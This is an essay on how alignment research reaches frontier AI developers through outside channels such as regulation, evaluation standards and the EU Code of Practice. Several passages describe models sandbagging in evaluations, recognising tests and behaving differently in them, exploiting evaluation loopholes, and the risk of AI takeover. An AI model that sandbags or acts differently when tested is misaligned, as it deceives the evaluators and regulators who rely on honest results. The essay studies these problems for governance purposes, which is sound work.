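# How alignment research reaches frontier AI developers other than by their own choice

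## The claim that laboratories take up only the research they find useful

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on measuring whether they do. For example, researchers might train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers so that it learns to give the answers they prefer, or test whether it lies when a lie would earn a higher rating. Universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies and AI companies all do such work. The systems that matter most for it belong to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People in the field usually call these companies laboratories or labs.

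Most people picture research done elsewhere reaching frontier AI developers through voluntary adoption, in which a developer uses a result because it judges the result useful, without any outside demand. For example, a team at OpenAI might read a paper on a cheaper way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, try the method, and use it in the next model. Many also assume that outside research can't change what developers do in any other way. If they are right, alignment research done outside these companies is wasted unless at least one of a handful of developers wants it.

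### Basic terms

Much of the research that outsiders can use consists of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of exercises in finding security holes in software. Evaluations mislead when a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. A model that could write a working cyberattack might hand in a broken one if its training had taught it that strong results lead to restrictions. To study such a flaw, researchers can build a model organism (a term borrowed from biology), which is a model deliberately trained to have the flaw. For instance, a team might train a model to hide its skill at chemistry and then see which tests expose the skill.

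Developers also write documents about risk. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. For example, the developer might promise to protect a model better against theft once it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI agent that writes code inside a company, the developer might argue that the agent lacks the skill to sabotage the code unnoticed and that monitoring would catch an attempt, and support each step with test results.

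An independent evaluator is a body outside a developer's control that tests the developer's models or reviews its practices, such as the non-profit METR. The standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable person or company. If a developer skipped a safety test that all its competitors ran, and harm followed, an injured person could argue that the developer had fallen below that standard.

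### Two forms of the claim

The claim has a strong form, that research no laboratory wants has no effect on frontier AI, and a weak form, that voluntary adoption is the main route and any others are minor. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute because that requires comparing how much research reaches developers by each route.

Contributors to online alignment forums have defended something close to the strong form of this claim. In one version, independent safety research has no influence on the direction of the leading laboratories. On this view, there are many theories of how to align a model and none is clearly best, so a laboratory picks one that its staff already know, that fits the kind of model it already builds, and that suits its leaders' taste. Only an approach that also made models more capable or cheaper could force a laboratory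 to change direction. Other contributors think that company leaders privately doubt the safety of what they are doing and would probably adopt an effective alignment method if given one, so nearly all the difficulty lies in inventing it. Both groups assume that the laboratory's choice decides the matter, though they disagree about how selective laboratories are.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position nearer to the weak form of the claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company publishes its safety techniques, rivals pick them up, and competition for talented staff spreads good practice. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he reports, those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei does not think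 this is enough, and he calls for legislation in the same essay. The adoption he describes is also not quite voluntary, since a job candidate who turns a company down over its safety record puts outside pressure on it.

The strong form is plausible mostly because developers control the models, the computing power and the release decisions. An outsider with a promising technique can try it on smaller open models or through a company's public interface, but cannot retrain the company's flagship model. Outsiders also don't usually approve launches. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment.

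Developers also weigh the alignment tax, the extra expense, delay or lost performance that a safety measure imposes on them. A filter that screens every answer for bioweapons advice uses computing power, slows the reply and sometimes blocks a harmless question from a biology student. One filter is manageable, but researchers have proposed many measures, each of which needs engineers to build and maintain it, and a company racing its competitors has reason to adopt only those with a low tax. Some people in the field therefore divide the work between technical research, which lowers the tax, and governance work, which gets developers to accept what remains. The strong form of the claim implies that governance work cannot do this.

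### The uneven-adoption argument

A forum post from 2026, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, goes a step further. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Its author accepts that safety research is optional for developers as long as no regulation backs it, and argues that good research may for that very reason do harm. The argument has four premises:

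1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely than cautious ones to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the standards that outside research recommends than reckless developers will.

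Suppose researchers show that another safeguard is necessary. Only the cautious companies install it, and it slows them down. The reckless companies pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to build even better ones. Soon the leading company is one of those most likely to cause a disaster.

The author compares three situations. The first, strong research with weak policy, is where the author thinks the world is now. In the second, both are weak, and cautious companies have only the modest safeguards they devised themselves, so they stay close enough to the leaders that luck or a breakthrough could put them ahead. In the third, both are strong, everyone has to pass the same checks, and companies that dodge them pay fines and lose customers. Surprisingly, the author ranks the first situation last, below the second, which has less safety research. The author recommends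 more money and people for lobbying and policy, ideally without cuts to research.

The replies under the post did little to test this claim. One reader, who admitted skimming most of the post, agreed that advocacy and policy were more likely to reduce risk, and suspected that many people choose research because they enjoy it. Another commenter agreed that the effective altruism movement draws in technical people who may underrate policy work. The author's own caveats test the claim more closely, and events later in 2026 are relevant to several of them.

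The first premise is a forecast. The author concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities today despite their different attitudes to safety, so the runaway lead has yet to appear. Whether it does depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously enough to slow itself down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. A rival that skips the wait gains up to two weeks with every new model in the research that is supposed to produce the runaway lead.

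The author calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. It mixes a point about time, which is fairly solid, with a point about money. Safety tests use computing power, and when a model fails one, engineers have to trace the fault and retrain. In the same November announcement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January; Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Some safeguards cost less, though. Anthropic (2026) reported, in the post introducing the third version of its framework, that it had put its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in place at reasonable cost.

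The author expects investors to prefer companies that spend on capabilities, and points to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense and its designation as a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. If investors valued caution, the author argues, they would be paying for safety research and pressing for rules. But Nolan (2026) later reported, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its value, as Scripps News noted, had reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. The jump is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors avoid cautious companies, though one day's share price is weak evidence and investors may have liked something else in the announcement.

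The third premise is close to true by definition if "reckless" means releasing and using powerful models with fewer checks. How much it matters depends on how safe the cautious companies are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". On that view, the gap between cautious and reckless companies is too narrow to support the argument, and which company leads matters less than whether any company should be racing.

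The fourth premise bears most directly on the claim about laboratories, and the record on it is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one, and that some companies have since added filters for bioweapons content like its own. No law required either step at the time, so affordable measures can spread fairly evenly without legal pressure. Amodei's account of rivals copying whatever wins recruits supports the same conclusion, though he is describing his own company's strategy. Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much it attracts recruits.

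The argument also treats safety research as a source of new burdens, and none of its four premises covers research that reduces existing ones. A study that exposes a new danger does create work for whoever takes it seriously, but a good deal of alignment research makes a known safeguard less burdensome. The argument includes a caveat that less burdensome testing might remove the slowdown. Research of that kind narrows the gap between cautious and reckless companies, because reluctant companies are more likely to adopt a safeguard that demands less of them. The argument is strongest for burdensome measures, which are also the ones for which outside demands matter most.

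*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) cites tentative estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much difference such demands could make. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world roughly like today's, where perhaps ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since reduced his estimate of the difference. These are one person's judgements, and part of the reduction in risk comes from giving technical work more time, so they do not show that research matters less than politics.

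### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A developer that adopts a measure may not keep it. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", each stricter than the last, and tied them to what a model could do. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outrun its safeguards.

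Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". Some conditional promises remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch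 up but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. The uneven-adoption argument was behind all three reasons. Anthropic's own policy argued that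 if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Two of the three reasons reflect a lack of outside demand, since no government was making competitors do the same or helping with what a single company could not do. The third reason is that the thresholds were ambiguous, because research had not produced evidence strong enough to persuade outsiders.

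People disagree about whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was ever a commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who helped shape the policy and was giving his personal view, wrote that Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky answered that in his past writing he had always expected such policies to work through government action. Another commenter, who had defended the policies years earlier, agreed that their value depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz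 reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to laboratories' promises.

The critics have the stronger case on the narrow point. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. No regulator, customer or court has a vote. But the practical loss in February was smaller than the headlines implied. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. In April the company added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). Nine months after dropping the pledge, it voluntarily delayed training for six weeks, and it is equally free to decide when to resume. Scripps News reported that Amodei called the delay a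 proactive step and said no particular danger had prompted it.

### What counts as an outside channel

Research can also reach a developer other than by its own choice, through an outside channel in which someone else turns a result into a demand on the developer. This channel has four links: a finding, a carrier, a demand and a changed practice. For example, the finding might be a university group's demonstration that models can sandbag in tests for dangerous skills. The carrier would be an official who reads the paper while drafting testing rules and adds a check for sandbagging. The rule would be the demand, and the developer's practice would change when its engineers ran the check before a release.

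Any link can fail. The finding may be too uncertain to build a rule on, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests. It may not be read by anyone with access to a regulator or a large customer. Researchers sometimes pass findings on themselves. In a forum exchange titled *I see no meaningful path to impact on safety*, one participant credited technical people such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with most of the effective public advocacy on AI risk. A demand may be so vague that existing practice already satisfies it, or the developer may comply on paper without changing what it does.

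When all four links seem to hold, two questions remain: whether the developer would have acted anyway, and whether the demand would move an unwilling developer. Both matter in the case of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in the autumn of 2026, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed, then advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic would have acted without the accord, since its commitment came first. It is doubtful that the accord would move an unwilling developer, because the signatories agreed to police themselves.

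The answer to the first question can change over time. A law that requires developers to do what they already do looks redundant when it passes, but it has an effect once one of them wants to stop. If a law had required Anthropic to keep its pause pledge in 2025, it would have changed nothing that year, but the company could not have dropped the pledge in February 2026 by a vote of its own board.

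## How research changes what outsiders can demand

Outsiders can only enforce a demand if they can describe what they want and check whether they got it. By making new demands practical, research can affect even a developer that has no interest in it. In a 2026 essay, a member of Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI models, describes two ways this happens. Better measurement lets other people see how companies behave and reward or punish them for it. Companies also have less reason to resist good conduct when cheaper methods make it affordable.

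The essay accepts that safety work inside a company depends largely on commercial pressure and its leaders' priorities, but argues that technical people can build the tools that rules need instead of becoming lobbyists.

### The historical cases

Several of the essay's cases come from climate policy. A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers that simulates the resistance of a road, so engineers can run a car indoors and get the same fuel reading each time. That consistency made fuel-economy standards possible. Continuous measurement of industrial carbon dioxide made cap-and-trade schemes possible, in which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute. Wind and solar power, meanwhile, became cheaper as production grew, until clean energy could win customers on price.

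Genetic sequencing of bacteria lets investigators trace a foodborne outbreak to its source and recall the right product. Subsidised milk depots first showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, then commercial investment lowered the cost, and mandatory standards followed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tests showed where the virus was spreading, and vaccines made preventing illness cheaper than keeping businesses shut.

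The author picked cases in which technology helped and none in which a good measurement changed nothing, although the opening case, methane, contains some of both outcomes.

### What happened with methane

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. According to the essay, infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, the EU responded by requiring satellite-verified standards for fuel imports, and operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. The claims about the EU requirement and the repairs are too strong.

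Article 28 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024) requires importers to show that new contracts cover only fuel whose producers measure and report methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's own. One way to do this is to buy from a producer that has independent verification and reports at the top level of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary scheme that the UN Environment Programme helped to create in 2014. Separately, Article 31 requires the European Commission to set up a public monitoring tool based on satellite data. When the Commission detects a very large leak, it notifies the country concerned and, where feasible, the producer, and asks for details of what they plan to do about it.

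Satellites can spot a major methane leak within days, but Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that only 13% of alerts lead to any response from the governments or companies responsible. That is still a large improvement on 2024, when just over 1% of more than 1,200 alerts had received a substantive response, according to UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen*.

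Turkmenistan is the best evidence that measurement can work. In 2023 satellite data showed that it had more very large methane leaks than any other country. National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism* reports that the findings encouraged its government to work with the UN and the EU, and that repairs have since stopped eight major leaks. But the country responded to only about a fifth of the 192 alerts it received in a year. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources worldwide by November 2026.

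Good measuring instruments made the import rules possible, but the rules lost political support before their main requirement took effect. By June 2026 at least 12 of the 27 member states backed a delay. Munster (2026), in *Big Oil's campaign to stop EU methane restrictions is working*, described this as a gain for the fossil fuel industry and the US government. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had also disrupted energy supplies. Importers feared they would not find enough compliant fuel and would face penalties, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Methane Regulation* (2026) explains. In November negotiators provisionally agreed to move the start of the Article 28 duty from January 2027 to January 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures*.

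### Where AI differs

A satellite can photograph a gas field without the operator's permission. An outside evaluator can question a public chatbot, but needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The essay's author hopes technology will ease this problem too. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it.

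AI models also differ from methane in that they may behave differently when tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Its engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company developing it intending that.

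The author concedes that it is also less obvious what to measure for AI. Carbon dioxide was a natural target because scientists understood how it warms the planet, but no single number has that role for AI. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take humans. It tracks how capable agents are becoming, but a regulator who wants to know whether an agent will deceive its user needs a different test.

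The comparison is weakest on cost. Solar power replaces coal power, so buyers save money by switching once solar is cheaper. A safety evaluation doesn't replace anything a developer would otherwise buy, so however cheap it becomes, it remains an extra expense unless customers or regulators want it. Pasteurisation is a closer match because it adds a step to production, and it eventually became a legal requirement. Vaccines are a poor match because they protect the person who takes them, whereas a safer model also protects many people who will never be its customers.

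Lower costs still matter, because evaluations of AI agents are expensive. METR often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, since it has to time people on the same tasks, run many trials and work out by hand why agents failed. The author's organisation builds software to speed up this work, so the author knows the costs first-hand but also has an interest in concluding that such tools are what governance lacks.

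### A simple model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people deciding whether to break a rule weigh what they gain against the penalty and their chance of getting caught. For a developer deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, the comparison looks like this:

c < b + pF

Here *c* is the cost of the measure and *b* is its private benefit to the developer, such as fewer complaints from customers. *F* is the fine for going without it, and *p* is the chance that a regulator catches the developer and imposes that fine. The developer adopts the measure when the cost is lower than the benefit plus the expected fine. (Negligence law has a similar-looking formula, but it uses the expected harm to other people in place of the fine.)

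Research can change three of these quantities. A more efficient safeguard lowers *c*, and a better test raises *p*. A study reveals a *b* that the developer had overlooked when it shows that a safeguard also prevents failures that drive customers away. Lawmakers set the size of the fine.

A developer with an annual turnover of 40 billion euros might face a rule requiring a measure that costs 100 million and brings it no benefit, so *b* is zero. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, then *F* is 1.2 billion. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is 60 million, and the developer saves money by ignoring the rule. If researchers devise a test that raises the chance to 15%, the expected fine rises to 180 million and adopting the measure becomes cheaper. Adopting it also becomes cheaper if the chance stays at 5% but researchers cut the cost of the measure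 to 50 million. Evidence of a private benefit worth 50 million would also be enough, because the benefit and the expected fine would total 110 million, more than the original cost of 100 million.

In this example, each extra percentage point of detection adds 12 million to the expected fine, but it would add nothing if there were no fine. This fits the methane record, since satellites made large leaks much easier to catch but an alert from a UN programme carries no penalty. A better test for deception is therefore worth more in a jurisdiction that punishes deceptive models than in one that only discourages them.

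The probability that a breach is fined, *p*, depends on the regulator's willingness to impose fines as well as on how well tests detect breaches. If a test catches half of all breaches and the regulator imposes a fine in one caught case out of ten, *p* is 5%. A perfect test would raise it only to 10%, and the regulator could cancel that gain by fining half as often.

The model omits several factors. Regulators can impose less than the maximum fine, and if the typical fine were a tenth of it, a 15% chance of getting caught would mean an expected fine of only 18 million. Other penalties could be much larger. A regulator might block sales, and this developer takes in 1.2 billion about every 11 days, so a ban across all its markets would soon cost more revenue than the largest fine. Reputation matters too, as Turkmenistan's repairs suggest. The developer's third option is to produce paperwork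 that looks like compliance but costs less than the real measure. An outsider needs a test that can distinguish the two to prevent this.

### What a result needs before outsiders can use it

Even if researchers publish a convincing demonstration that a model deceives its users, a regulator can't turn it directly into a rule. The rule needs a quantity to measure, a method that gives the same result when others use it, a threshold for acceptable results, and someone able to run the test.

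Lawmakers have often written rules before anyone had a way to measure or verify compliance. In *Position* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the techniques then available. Rules against bias had no agreed measure because researchers had no accepted definition of fairness. The EU set a measurable threshold for reporting very large models, 10^25 computing operations in training, but outsiders could not verify whether a company was training such a model. For many risks, nobody had yet built an evaluation.

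Even where tests exist, reproducibility is a problem. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field's most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. A typical claim is that outside testers found no dangerous increase in a model's ability to help build weapons. To check it, a reader would need the testing procedure, the range of the tests, the threshold for a dangerous increase, and the reasoning behind that threshold. Developers almost never publish the procedure or the reasoning.

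The proposal would require anyone submitting a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to list each safety claim about a frontier model, the evidence needed to check it, and how much of that evidence others may see. The test questions, code and scoring rules would be public by default. If releasing them would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine them and publish a statement on whether they are adequate. If even a panel can't see the evidence, the paper could include the claim as background but couldn't use it to support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

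Each claim would also need a scope statement covering which version of the model the researchers tested, in what setting, with which other components, and what remains uncertain. In the proposal's invented example, a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. According to the scope statement, the researchers did not give the model the software it would need to act as an agent, estimate the error rate of the AI that graded its answers, or check whether the model recognised the test. An official who read only the headline might think the matter settled, but the scope statement would show them which tests to request next.

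To the objection that companies might publish elsewhere, Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. That is plausible for research papers, but developers make many of their most important safety claims in reports released alongside a new model, which no conference reviews. The standard would apply to those reports only if a regulator or customer adopted it. Reproducibility also doesn't make a test valid, because a model that recognises an evaluation can give the same misleading result every time.

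Even when a test score is reproducible, someone with authority still has to decide what score is good enough. If a model refuses 94% of harmful requests in a standard test, research can show how often its answers to the other 6% would give real help to a criminal. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, the model's benefits and who bears the risk.

Skilled testers are scarce as well. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the laboratories under review, so they would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes to their confidential panel. Methane regulation may face a similar shortage. The Commission's review of the EU rules, due by January 2028, will examine whether there are enough independent verifiers.

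### The International AI Safety Report

Officials who draft rules rarely have time to read hundreds of technical papers and decide which to trust. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews and assesses much of this research for them. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A team of more than 30 writers prepared the second edition, published in February 2026. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers kept full discretion over the text.

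The report by Bengio and colleagues summarizes evidence without recommending policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no demands itself, but it gives officials a common account of what researchers know, including uncomfortable findings such as the growing difficulty of testing models before release.

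Experts chosen by many governments had the chance to examine and dispute the report's findings during its review, which makes it harder for an official to dismiss the findings as the view of one research group. The review isn't evidence that any government acted on them. The report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. To show that the report had influence, one would have to find a requirement that changed after officials read it, or a drafting document that relied on it.

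Even a close match between the report and a later law would be weak evidence that research had shaped the law, because the report also describes what companies already do. It notes that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some voluntary practices into legal requirements. A lawmaker who took the idea of a safety framework from the report would be adopting a practice that developers had devised themselves.

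## The European Union's Code of Practice and its "state of the art" requirement

The European Union's rules for advanced AI models tie developers to outside research more directly than the developers' own safety frameworks do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to test and assess their models with state-of-the-art methods, even if they would prefer older or cheaper ones.

### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

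The AI Act places duties on every "provider", meaning a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers whose models carry "systemic risk". These are models about as capable as the most advanced ones, which could harm health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

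A voluntary code specifies which tests a provider should run and how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, details that Article 55 leaves out. The full text, published in three chapters on 10 July 2025, is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter (here called "the Code") is only for the few companies with systemic-risk models.

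The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers. It receives the documents that the Code requires and can investigate providers whether or not they have signed. The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act, so signing involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than devising another method. However, the Code's first objective includes a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for official European technical standards, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term.

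The Commission left the drafting to independent experts. The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues lists nine chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led one working group, Matthias Samwald led another, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led a third. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair, was first author of the 2024 paper that compared AI policy documents with the measuring techniques then available. Some of the people who could bring research into the Code were therefore researchers themselves, so the process did not depend on officials finding the right papers.

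### Who has signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list.

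Meta must still comply with Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own methods meet the article's requirements. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies do this by comparing their methods with the Code's and explaining any gaps. The Code can therefore serve as a standard of comparison even for a company that rejected it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe.

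Article 55 itself requires evaluations with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so a company that hasn't signed the Code also has to keep up with research. But it hasn't committed itself to the Code's definition of "state of the art". Meta could argue that in the Act the phrase means something close to ordinary industry practice, and the Commission could not settle the argument just by citing the Code's glossary.

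### Best practice and the state of the art

The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines two standards that people often treat as the same thing.

| | Best practice | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in the Code | The methods "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best for assessing and reducing those risks | "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" |
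| Whose acceptance counts | The providers' | Left open |
| How the standard rises | Providers accept a better method | Anyone moves the forefront |

If the Code required only best practice, providers as a group would control the standard. A university might publish a better way of catching models that sandbag, but best practice would not change as long as no provider accepted it. Under a state-of-the-art requirement, once the new method is at the forefront, a signatory that keeps using an inferior one falls short of its commitment, even though no provider has accepted the new method and nobody has amended the Code. As written, the requirement contradicts the claim that research reaches developers only when they want it.

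Taken literally, the definition also raises the standard over time. Once every provider has adopted the university's method, that method becomes best practice, and the state of the art must be something more advanced. If nothing better existed at that point, a sensible regulator would presumably accept the best available method.

The requirement to reach at least the state of the art applies to most of the work of assessing a model:

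- Measure 3.2 applies it to evaluations of what the model can do and tends to do.
- Appendix 3.2 applies it to elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example by giving it better tools or extra training. Testers also have to minimise the risk that the model deceives them by sandbagging.
- Measure 3.3 applies it to risk modelling, in which the provider works out the steps by which a model could lead to harm.
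- Measure 3.4 applies it to estimates of how likely and how severe that harm would be.
- Appendix 3.3 applies it to tests of whether safeguards work, including against people who try to break them.

The provider's safety framework must also be state of the art. The wording is looser for safeguards, where signatories must adopt "appropriate" safety measures and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. An appropriate measure can come from best practice, the state of the art or something newer, provided it is suitable and necessary for its purpose. One of the Code's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation) adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

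Because of this difference, someone who invents a better test for deception can point to a specific duty to use state-of-the-art tests, while the inventor of a training method that makes models less deceptive has to argue that existing methods are no longer appropriate, which is harder to show.

New research can also affect a model that is already on the market. Signatories must update their risk report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests. If researchers showed six months after a model's launch that it had recognised its safety tests and behaved differently in them, the developer might have to assess it again.

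### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a signatory has trained a model far better than its predecessor at finding security holes in software. The company should already have a frontier safety framework (a "Framework" in the Code) with tiers for each risk. During training, it ran quick automated tests at points it chose in advance, such as each doubling of the computing power used.

Before release, the company has to carry out a full assessment, beginning with the risks. Four are compulsory under the rules that Samwald and colleagues drew up:

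- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company also has to look for other risks, using a list that includes harm to privacy and concentration of power. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

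Next, the company gathers evidence. The Code suggests methods such as reviewing the research literature, and the company must use what it learns to design its tests. Those tests might include simulated attacks (red-teaming), studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and model organisms. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario, so if the criminals would connect it to hacking tools, the testers must too. They also need enough time and adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases. The company then uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

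Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well. They must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, and they can't depend on the company financially or take its instructions on what to conclude. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and it can't store or analyse their test runs without permission.

A company can skip the external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with acceptable risks. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter. The exemption also requires that the company foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no change that would materially increase the risk. Models that were on the market before the Code came out can serve as the comparison without going through the Code's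 assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The exemption spares companies the cost of outside tests on a smaller or cheaper model. It wouldn't cover the cyberattack risk in this example, because the new model is so much better at finding security holes.

A company is also exempt if it tries to find qualified evaluators and fails. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. When it judges whether the risk is acceptable, it has to allow for the uncertainty left by the missing evaluation. Companies could more easily stretch this exemption, because skilled testers are scarce and the company itself makes the first judgement about who is qualified, though it has to explain to the AI Office why no outsider tested the model.

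The company then compares the results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company sets the tiers itself and must justify them. They must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The state-of-the-art requirement governs how well the company measures the risk, but no comparable rule fixes how much risk is too much. Researchers can therefore more easily force a developer to discover that its model is dangerous than to treat the danger as unacceptable.

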